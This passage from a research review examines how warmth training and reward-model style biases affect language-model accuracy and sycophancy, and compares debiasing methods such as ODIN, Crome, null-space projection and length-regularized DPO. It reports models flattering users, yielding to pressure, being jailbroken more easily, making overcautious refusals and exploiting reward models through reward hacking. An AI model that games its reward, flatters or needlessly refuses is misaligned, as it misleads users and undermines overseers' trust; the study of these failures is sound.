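Differences between the experiments may also matter. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, twice the learning rate that the earlier study used for its open models, and more multiple-choice questions. Only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. It was the only model whose MMLU score fell in the earlier study, which did not train a cold version of it for comparison. Small models may lose more accuracy from any fine-tuning.

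ChatGPT wrote the original replies in its own style, so they aren't a perfectly neutral baseline either. GPT-4o could also have improved their quality while making them warmer, which could hide some of the harm from warmth in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

We therefore can't attribute the full 7.43 points to warmth. But the warm models did worse than the cold ones trained on the same conversations, so style affected accuracy. A better experiment would train the larger models on original, warm and cold replies, then test all three versions with sad and mistaken users.

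### Warmth from prompts and reinforcement learning

A warm system prompt can help one model and harm another. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B the earlier study's warmth instructions and compared the results with those from a plain prompt. Llama's accuracy rose from 39% to 65% on the math benchmark GSM8K but fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. The researchers suspect the long, detailed prompt helped Llama organize its mathematics.

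GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently, since the test required an exact match. The model's scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by only 1 and 2 points.

With a prompt that asked for warmth but put accuracy first, both models scored higher than with the plain prompt on TruthfulQA, MedQA and a test of empathy in counseling. A friendly tone therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, though both models still sided with the user on most opinion questions.

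The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning. For each of 3,000 emotional prompts, the model wrote several responses, each containing a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. A judge model scored whether the analysis captured those feelings, whether the reply was warm, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores with a smaller one for general quality and a penalty for very long responses. The quality score included accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

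After training, the model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points, while GSM8K and TruthfulQA stayed the same and MedQA rose by 2 points. Some trade-off remained, but only on certain tests. The researchers ran this experiment once, with one model, and did not train a comparison model on the same prompts for something other than empathy. The fall on MASK amounts to only seven or eight of its 125 questions.

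### Telling warmth from sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues counted wrong answers, so a model that comforted the user was still marked correct if it gave the right fact. Advice is often hard to score this way because it has no single correct answer, but a test that treated every kind word as sycophancy would give colder models better scores.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) has one score for sycophancy, such as giving in to pressure or praising someone without good reason. A separate score covers whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions.

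To test this separation, they took 50 requests for advice from ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy benchmark, and had a model write two replies to each. Both replies were meant to have the same warm opening sentence and the same two or three sentences of reasoning. One ended with the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user's view. In one case, new parents had banned the grandparents from holding their baby for refusing flu shots, but gave priority to relatives who had tried to get vaccinated. The supported conclusion was that the parents should apply one rule to everyone.

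The table shows how often each test flagged the replies as sycophantic:

| Test | Supported conclusion | Endorsement of the user |
|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT, acknowledging feelings | 100% | 96% |
| ELEPHANT, accepting the user's framing | 10% | 88% |
| FIGS | 0% | 96% |

ELEPHANT's measure of acknowledgment could not distinguish the good replies from the sycophantic ones, because both were warm. Its framing measure did much better on these pairs. But when the researchers wrote correct replies in other ways, the framing measure flagged 70% to 96% of them, while FIGS flagged 0% to 10%.

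The pairs were fairly easy to tell apart, whereas real sycophancy can be subtler. In the printed example, which is shortened, the sycophantic reply calls the user "an incredible parent" and the grandparents selfish. The FIGS judge may have reacted to such obvious flattery as well as to the unsupported conclusion.

FIGS uses longer conversations, in which a simulated user sends five messages and can push back on the model's replies. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models on 390 sycophancy scenarios and 110 about acknowledging the user. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Almost all of these failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

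Telling the eight models to put accuracy first made them all less sycophantic but colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. When the prompt asked for both accuracy and warmth, its sycophancy failures fell to 24.9% and it almost never failed to acknowledge the user properly. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 8.2% with the combined prompt and to 3.1% with the accuracy prompt.

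The balanced prompt avoided most of the trade-off, but the researchers had tuned it to the same rules that the judge applied. The experiment also changed only the models' instructions, so it can't show whether warmth training would make sycophancy worse.

### Training with disagreeable users

One possible remedy is to train models on conversations in which a warm reply doesn't simply go along with the user. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried a version of this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They gave the disagreeable persona to the user, rewriting the user's messages to sound skeptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, and rewrote the model's replies to be warm and calming.

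The new method was meant to prevent warm models from complying with harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues had not found this problem, but in this study ordinary warmth training made two of four small models easier to jailbreak (trick or persuade into answering a harmful request). The new method lowered the rates of jailbreaks and harmful answers in all four models. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage over ordinary warmth training was statistically significant for jailbreaks in one model and for harmful answers in two.

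Both parts of the rewriting seemed to matter. Changing only the users' messages made the models safer, but two of them became less warm than before training. Adding the calming replies made all four warmer than their original versions. But Llama gained only about half as much warmth as it did from ordinary warmth training (0.017 against 0.030 on the researchers' scale). Llama also had one of the clearest safety gains, some of which could have come from its smaller increase in warmth.

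The scoring is another weakness. A program searched each answer for about 30 typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counted an answer without one as harmful. A warm model may apologize more often, so the program could count its apologies as refusals. In the paper's example, the improved model responds to a request for torture methods by apologizing and saying it isn't sure what the user means. It gives no harmful advice, but it doesn't clearly refuse either.

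Cheung and Yang's models scored 1.5 to 3.9 points lower on MMLU than the original models, but they weren't tested on resisting false beliefs or answering open-ended factual questions. Researchers could test whether the method protects accuracy by giving the models Ibrahim and colleagues' questions from sad and mistaken users. The method might also need different training conversations, since training on blunt users who are right doesn't teach a model how to correct friendly users who are wrong.

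## Which training methods try to separate style from substance?

Developers can try to keep style out of training by changing the preference data, the reward model or the chat model's objective, or by choosing a different kind of reward. Most published methods target length, which is easy to count. Several bring the correlation between length and reward close to zero, but there is less evidence that they improve a model's answers. One method that worked for length and hedging did not work for agreement with users' mistakes.

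### Changing the preference data

The simplest way to reduce length bias is to balance the preference pairs so that longer answers win as often as shorter ones. A developer groups the pairs by their difference in length and removes some from whichever side wins more often. This assumes that a reward model learns to favor length from the overall imbalance. But when Singhal and colleagues balanced one of their datasets, the correlation between length and reward barely fell. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a different method, notes that the other changes Singhal and colleagues made to reward-model training either left a sizeable correlation or made the reward model less accurate. Balancing can also remove pairs in which the longer answer won because it was more complete.

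Other methods add pairs of answers to the training data. A reward model trained in the usual way can't distinguish an answer that won because it suited the prompt from one that won because it had features that would look good under any prompt. *RRM* (2024) therefore adds pairs that match an answer to one prompt with a random answer to another. For the Everest question, the plain "about 70 °C" might be paired with a long, well-formatted answer about filing taxes. The plain answer wins, so the reward model can't rely on formatting to predict the result.

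*RRM* reports that the added pairs made reward models more accurate and led to better chat models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective. But these pairs may do little to help a reward model reject the well-formatted Everest answer with the wrong temperature. That answer is on topic, whereas an answer about taxes is easy to reject because it is off topic. *RRM* suggests filtering the added pairs and matching the answers' superficial features.

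*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment. Its method, Crome, starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes of an answer affect its quality. A language model then rewrites answers to change particular attributes. If the change affects substance, the better version wins, and if it affects only style, the pair counts as a tie. For the short Everest answer, the pairs might look like this:

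| Change to the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| 70 °C becomes 85 °C | Original wins |
| Explanation of air pressure added | New version wins |
| Same facts placed under headings | Tie |

A tie pushes the two scores together. If d is the gap between the scores, the usual training penalty is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. For a tie, a developer can average the penalties for the two possible verdicts:

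−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.693, when the reward model gives both versions the same score (d = 0). If it scores the version with headings 0.5 points higher, the penalty rises to 0.724.

The paper reports that its method produced more robust reward models and better-trained chat models than standard methods did. The method relies on the rewriting model to change only what it should. In Soumik's length test, some answers meant to be longer came out shorter. If a rewrite drops a useful step along with the headings, the tie label is wrong, and the reward model learns that the step doesn't matter.

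Crome also requires developers to decide in advance which attributes matter. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* instead adds answers to the training data that are designed to expose the reward model's errors, and reports that the resulting reward models were harder to exploit. Such answers could reveal a bias that nobody had listed, though someone still has to establish that the high-scoring answers are bad.

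### Giving length its own score

The *ODIN* researchers left the preference data alone and changed the reward model. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer, called a head, that turns its internal signals into a score. They used two heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and trained the sum of the two scores to predict the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(Q_A + L_A − Q_B − L_B)

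This formula alone doesn't determine what each head learns, because any division of the total score would predict the same choices. The researchers therefore added a second training term:

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

Its lowest value is −1, which it reaches when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect correlation with length. A third term, |w_Q · w_L|, where w_Q and w_L are the two heads' weights, discourages the heads from using the same internal signals. This term is zero when the weights are at right angles. After training, the researchers discarded the length head and used only the quality score as the reward.

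They trained the model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. These are the results on separate test pairs:

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between length and reward | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
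| Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and overall accuracy fell by less than a point. But when raters preferred the shorter answer, the quality head agreed with them less than half the time. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies in the table imply that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation can be near zero despite this preference because the researchers minimized it across batches of answers to different prompts, whereas each test pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

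Chat models trained with the quality head did better than those trained with the ordinary reward. GPT-4 was the judge, and because it also favors long answers, the researchers compared models whose answers had similar average lengths. At averages of 210 tokens or more, the best models trained with the quality head beat the best trained with the ordinary reward, even though the latter had more tuning and, in some runs, a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred the quality head's models at matched lengths.

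The method needs a style feature that a program can measure, and the researchers tested it only on length. Like Arena's style control, it can also remove credit for useful detail.

Combining several reward models is a more general defense. According to work cited in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, this slows but doesn't prevent reward hacking, in which a chat model raises its score without giving better answers. Reward models trained on the same preferences probably share many of the same biases.

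### Correcting a finished reward model

Some developers use a reward model that someone else trained, or can't afford to train it again. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct its scores afterward. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they calculate the average score, m, of answers of about the same length, then subtract the difference:

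corrected gap = (r_A − r_B) − (m(length of A) − m(length of B))

Suppose answers of about 400 characters average 1.2 points and answers of about 1,600 characters average 2.0. If a long answer scores 2.3 and a short one scores 1.8, the long answer leads by 0.5 points. But answers of those lengths differ by 0.8 points on average, so the corrected gap is −0.3 and the short answer wins. In practice, the researchers fit a smooth curve through the scores, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to answers with unusual scores.

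The calculation is right only if long answers are no better on average than short ones. If 0.5 of the 0.8 points reflected fuller explanations, the correction should have been 0.3, and the long answer should still have won.

Huang and colleagues tested their correction on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a set of prompts with a better and a worse answer to each. Their best version, which also included an ordinary length penalty, raised the average score by 3.11 points and lowered no model's score by more than about a point. Without the penalty, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02. They fitted the correction to the same answers they used for testing, but didn't use the labels. Applying the method to headings, lists and bold text gave a gain of 1.86 points.

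The corrected rewards also helped train chat models. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.0% with the original reward, 48.4% with a length penalty and 50.5% with the correction. The simple penalty achieved most of the gain, but the correction takes only 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

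The null-space projection that Fein and colleagues used on hedging and length works inside the reward model, before the head calculates a score. At that point the model represents a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. The researchers average the vectors for wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector, p, is the direction in which h typically moves when an answer becomes wordier.

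They then subtract just enough of p from each vector to leave nothing in that direction. If the amount to subtract is c, the remainder h − cp must be at right angles to p:

p · (h − cp) = 0

Since p · p = 1, this gives c = p · h. The corrected vector is therefore

h_null = h − (p · h)p

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose that making an answer wordier adds (3, 4) to its vector. That change has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the head simply reports the first number as the reward. Here are three invented answers:

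| Answer | Vector | Reward before | Corrected vector | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | (4, 1) | 4 | (2.08, −1.56) | 2.08 |
| Correct, wordy | (7, 5) | 7 | (2.08, −1.56) | 2.08 |
| Wrong, wordy | (5, 6) | 5 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.32 |

For the short, correct answer, p · h is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Subtracting 3.2 times p from h leaves (2.08, −1.56). Before this correction, the wrong answer got a higher reward than the short, correct one because the wrong answer was wordy. After it, both correct answers get the same reward, which is higher than the wrong answer's.

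The projection also reduces the reward for correctness. A short, wrong answer would have the vector (2, 2), so the short, correct answer originally led it by 2 points. After the projection, the lead falls to 1.76 because the directions for correctness and wordiness partly overlap. If the two directions were the same, the projection would remove the whole difference.

On the GSM8K test with short and wordy solutions, the projection helped most of the newer reward models choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Ai2's model improved from 56.2% to 75.5% and the larger Skywork Qwen model from 71.0% to 81.4%, while their accuracy on short correct answers hardly changed. DeBERTa had the opposite bias, toward wordy answers. The projection removed that bias but left the model slightly worse than guessing, as its accuracy on wordy correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%.

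The method also nearly eliminated the newer models' loss of accuracy when a correct answer contained a hedge, but it weakened their preference for directness. On questions they could answer correctly, these models had preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, but afterward they preferred it in only 56% to 77%. A chat model trained with the corrected reward might therefore learn to hedge on things it knows.

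The best amount of the direction to remove depends on the model. In a related test, the researchers added confidence ratings of low, medium or high to answers and measured how well the rating each model scored highest correlated with whether the answer was correct. Removing the full rating directions raised the larger Skywork Qwen model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing 1.5 times as much reduced it to 0.01. Ai2's model did best with half the usual amount removed.

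Across the five reward models, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers say this is not a meaningful loss, but their threshold was 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

### How the two corrections compare

Fein and colleagues used best-of-N to compare their projection with Huang and colleagues' length calibration. For each prompt, they kept the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 64. The correlations below are between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. Each is the average absolute value across five reward models.

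| | No correction | Length calibration | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation on GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Length calibration reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when AlpacaEval answers from all prompts were combined. But some of this correlation could arise because certain prompts need longer answers and also tend to receive higher scores. Subtracting it can then create a length bias among answers to the same prompt. The larger Skywork Qwen model, for example, had almost no length bias within GSM8K questions (−0.005), but after calibration the correlation was 0.134.

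The projection's gain in accuracy came entirely from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models averaged 69.4% before and after. Their length bias within each question was already close to zero, so the projection had little to correct.

On AlpacaEval, the judge compared the answers each reward model chose before and after the projection. Four of the reward models chose better answers afterward, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. Ai2's model chose significantly worse ones, with a win rate of 46.2%. The projection's developers ran this comparison themselves and didn't train chat models with either correction.

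Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. On the BigBench questions, the larger Skywork Qwen model accepted 36.5% of wrong suggestions before the projection and 16.0% after it. But on questions it couldn't answer alone, it also accepted fewer correct suggestions (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On the mathematics questions, Ai2's model accepted more wrong suggestions after the projection (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer helpful ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

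The reward models seem to represent good and bad agreement in much the same way. A simple classifier trained to separate the two using the models' internal signals scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier for wordy and concise answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Removing the direction for agreement therefore removes good agreement too. To tell good agreement from bad, a reward model has to detect whether the user is right.

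### Penalizing length while the chat model trains

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning:

reward used in training = r − α × length

The penalty per token, α, is hard to choose. Suppose a padded answer scores 0.5 points higher than a concise one and is 50 tokens longer. With α at 0.01, the penalty exactly cancels its lead. If the padded answer is 100 tokens longer instead, the concise one leads by 0.5 points. Training could turn that lead into a strong preference for the concise answer, even if the extra tokens contained something the user needed.

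The right length penalty also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues used the same penalty for several reward models and found that it usually helped, but made one model worse and had no effect on another. In the *ODIN* experiments, a length penalty improved the balance between quality and length, but removing length from the reward improved it more. The relationship between length and reward can also change during training as the chat model's answers change.

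Penalizing one feature of a model's answers can change others. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, the model's answers became shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Length in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Maiya and colleagues used for character training, starts from the ideal RLHF policy, π = π_ref × e^(reward/β) / Z, and solves for the reward:

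reward = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z

A chat model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each answer. Z cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a training penalty for each pair, where w is the winner and l the loser:

−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

Training lowers this penalty by raising the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's above its value in the starting model. The developer needs only the pairs and two copies of the chat model, one of which stays fixed.

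DPO can still exaggerate length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained small models on two public datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Models trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

Park and colleagues subtracted α × length from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation. This adds one term inside the training penalty:

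−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) + α(length of w − length of l))

If the winner is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. At the start of training, the two log terms are zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the new term and α at 0.01, a pair whose winner is 50 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.38, and one whose winner is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62.

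The new term kept answers much closer to their original length. With β unchanged, it made no statistically significant difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Ordinary DPO can also produce shorter answers if β is high, but a high β limits every kind of change to the model. In the main result, models with the new term and a lower β had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models with answers of similar length. The gain seems to come from restricting length without restricting other changes.

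Results during training fit this explanation. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily and ended higher, and the answers were about half as long as ordinary DPO's.

However, the correction did not remove the link between length and the implied reward. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward, even for models trained with the correction. A developer who checked only the training data would have missed this, because the implied reward had little or no correlation with length there.

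A later method, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reduces the influence of length on how DPO calculates an answer's probability. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long answers contribute more terms. The paper reports answers 10% to 40% shorter and better performance, especially in reasoning. Like most of the other length methods, this one does not adjust for tone or expressed confidence.

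### Choosing a different reward

When a program can check an answer, style has no direct influence on the reward. A checker for the Everest question could extract the temperature and give 1 point if it is from 68 to 72 °C, or 0 otherwise. The long answer with 85 °C would score 0 however well it was formatted. All correct answers would score the same, so the ideal policy would keep their relative probabilities the same as in the starting model. If the starting model used headings in 30% of its correct answers, the trained model would too.

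This protection depends on the quality of the check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only two simple tests, correctness barely improved. Even a complete set of tests doesn't measure whether the user can understand the answer.

When a program can't check an answer, a developer can break quality into a rubric of separate items. A judge gives a verdict on each item, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts. An item such as "gives a temperature near 70 °C" leaves the judge much less room for taste than "Which answer is better?" does, though an item such as "explains clearly" leaves more room than the temperature item.

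Judges can bring style bias back through those vaguer items. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted items, and the judge marks a plain answer as clear 60% of the time but the same answer with headings 90% of the time. The headings raise the average reward by 0.06 points. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of using headings by 1.8 if β is 0.1, and by 20 if β is 0.02.

Tests of automated judges suggest this is a real risk. Soumik's combined method, which included a rubric, barely reduced Gemini's preference for Markdown. Precise rubric items don't remove the risk entirely, since hedges swayed GPT-4o even when it had a reference answer. But length hardly affected the judge's scores in the polymer study, where the judge also had a detailed description of each score.

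None of these experiments trained a chat model on the rubric scores, so they don't show how much of the bias a model would learn. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same rubric, with the judge reading one model's original answers and the other's answers after a program had removed the formatting. They could compare how often each model used headings and answered correctly.

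Developers may also want to reward style, for example in a chatbot that should sound warm. A separate reward for style makes the intended trade-off with substance explicit. But if that reward has too much weight, a warm, wrong answer can score higher than a dry, correct one. User feedback may have favored flattery in a similar way in the GPT-4o update.

The developer could instead award points for warmth only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer would then score 0 however heavily warmth was weighted, and warmth would affect only the ranking of correct answers. This requires a reliable check for correctness, which Shi and colleagues lacked when they rewarded empathy. OpenAI's trouble with goblins also suggests that a separate reward for one personality may still affect a model's other conversations.

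The table lists each method's known weaknesses.

| Method | Where it acts | Bias it addresses | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pairs | Preference data | Length | May barely reduce the bias; discards useful pairs |
| Answers from other prompts | Preference data | Features that look good under any prompt | Off-topic answers are easy to reject |
| Rewrites that change chosen attributes | Preference data | Any attribute the developer lists | Rewrites may change other things |
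| Separate length head | Reward model, during training | Length | Still often chose the longer answer when raters preferred the shorter |
| Length calibration | Reward model, after training | Length and Markdown | Can create a bias among answers to the same prompt |
| Null-space projection | Reward model, after training | Length and hedging | Fails on agreement with the user; can reward needless hedging |
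| Length penalty | Chat model's objective | Length | Hard to set; can make answers overconfident and less accurate |
| Length-regularized DPO | Chat model's objective | Length | Implied reward still correlates with length on new answers |
| Checkable reward | Choice of reward | All style biases in the verdict | Suits few tasks; weak tests reward wrong answers |
| Rubric | Choice of reward | Vague overall impressions | The judge's own style bias can return |
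| Separate rewards for correctness and manner | Choice of reward | Unintended trade-offs between the two | Manner can outweigh correctness |

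## Does removing one style bias create another?

It can, at least in a small model under a strong penalty. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers during training, their model wrote shorter ones but also got more factual questions wrong and claimed slightly more confidence in its answers. They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a developer removes one bias from the reward and training then exploits another. They also argue that the usual tests of a correction can't reveal the problem.

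### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The rewards came from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested for bias.

They trained the chat model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes several answers (four here). The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

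The researchers subtracted a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from each reward. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained the model four times at each setting, with different random seeds. The penalty is heavy when λ is 8. An extra 50 tokens then lower the reward by 4 points, and by the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that leads by 4 points should win 98% of the time.

After training, each model answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. It also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

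| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The runs with λ = 0 used the same prompts, reward model and algorithm, but no penalty. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed about the same as before training, so the changes at λ = 8 came from the penalty and not from RLHF itself. Those changes were statistically significant, while the changes in confidence and accuracy at λ = 4 were at or near the threshold for significance.

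The model's confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether its answer was correct. Its confidence was higher for the correct answer than for the incorrect one in 72% of pairs without the penalty and 65% with λ at 8.

The model became more overconfident mainly because it got more questions wrong. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, as accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4.

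The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, a single model's margin of error would be only about 3 points, so the four runs must have differed a lot.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals rather than wrong facts. A refusal would count as an error, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalized models refused more questions. They think refusals are an unlikely explanation, partly because they graded the answers against a fixed key, but that doesn't rule them out.

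They also report a calibration error of 41 points at λ = 8. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, so on the same set of answers it can't be smaller than the overall gap, which was 43 points. The two figures therefore probably cover slightly different answers, perhaps because some answers had no readable confidence.

### Did training move from length to confidence?

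The experiment doesn't show why confidence rose. Lamparth and colleagues point out that reward models often penalize hedging, as Fein and colleagues found. When training also penalizes length, the model can raise its score in two ways by dropping phrases like "I think" and "but check", because the answer becomes both shorter and more confident.

But a length penalty could remove hedges even if the reward model neither favored nor penalized them, since hedges take up tokens. The penalty also rewards a short answer whether it is right or wrong. To separate these explanations, one could train a model with the length penalty alone and see whether its confidence rises as much. Lamparth and colleagues suggest another test, checking whether the reward model scores confident answers higher than unsure ones of the same length.

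They also tested sycophancy by having a user question the model's answers. As λ rose, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its correct answers, with no clear trend. It had abandoned 65% before training, so its sycophancy had limited room to increase.

Related experiments have found other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite one that applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' answers still got worse late in training, which the experiment's researchers attributed to overcautious refusals. They supported this with examples but didn't check whether the models refused more often than an unpenalized model.

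The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports milder results from a short research project that used GRPO with a length penalty to train two models, Qwen3 4B and Nemotron Nano 8B, on mathematics. The models took some shortcuts, but the researchers found nothing too concerning. In a test where some questions came with a hint, the models' written reasoning became more faithful, meaning it better reflected what had influenced their answers. The task and measurements were different, so this isn't a replication.

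The first experiment's result may therefore depend on the task, the model and the size of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and they cut answers off at 256 tokens during training.

### How correlated features change together

Developers usually estimate a correction for style bias on a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in a preference dataset. Training then makes some answers much more common than they were. If short answers tend to be confident, training a model to write short answers may also make its answers more confident, even though the developer never changed the reward for confidence.

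Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Suppose the reward model gives an answer *a* points per unit of length, *b* per unit of confidence and *w* per unit of quality, but only quality matters. In the starting model's answers, each of these features has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

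As before, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). If a feature follows a normal distribution, a reward of c points per unit moves its average by c/β, and moves the average of any correlated feature by the correlation times c/β. The new averages are

length = (a + ρb + σw) / β

confidence = (ρa + b) / β

quality = (σa + w) / β

Removing the reward for length sets a to 0. Confidence therefore changes by −ρa/β and quality by −σa/β.

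In this example with invented numbers, a, b, w and β all equal 1. Longer answers hedge more, so ρ is −0.5, and they are slightly better, so σ is 0.3.

| Average after training | Original reward | Length reward removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The reward for confidence is one point per unit in both columns. Confidence rises after the correction because the reward for length had encouraged long, hedged answers. Quality falls because long answers were a little better. A developer who looked only at the corrected reward model would think the correction was perfect, since it removed the reward for length and left the other two rewards unchanged.

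Features of real answers can be correlated in ways a developer might not expect. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. But this is only a correlation, and it disappeared when the researchers measured endorsement using the models' separate one-word verdicts instead of their full answers.

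### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed, and whether any spurious feature changed other than the one the developer meant to correct.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
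|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. Or the feature may have carried information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more complete. In that case, even a partial correction can do harm.

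The classification depends heavily on what the researchers count as true quality. They called the training experiment harmful substitution because they measured true quality by TriviaQA accuracy and treated confidence as spurious. If they had used MMLU accuracy, which didn't fall, the same runs would count as neutral substitution. If they had treated confidence as part of an answer's substance, and no other spurious feature had changed, the runs would count as overcorrection.

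The researchers also count any change in another spurious feature as "substitution", even a decrease. If ρ were +0.5 in the worked example, confidence would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. Both biases would then be weaker, but the researchers would still classify the result as substitution because quality fell. Their method compares only averages, so it would miss a model that became overconfident on some questions and equally underconfident on others.

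The outcome can also depend on which fixed set of answers the developer uses to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that curved with length, so its slope differed between short and long answers. Estimating the correction on answers of average length led to harmful substitution, while estimating it on much shorter answers led to success with a side effect.

### Why a fixed set can't settle the matter

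Suppose four developers use the same reward model and correct it for length in the same way. They test the correction on the same fixed set, in which length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated. But each developer trains a different chat model, and in those models' own answers the features are correlated. With a, b, w and β all at 1, the formulas above give these results:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
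|---|---|---|---|---|
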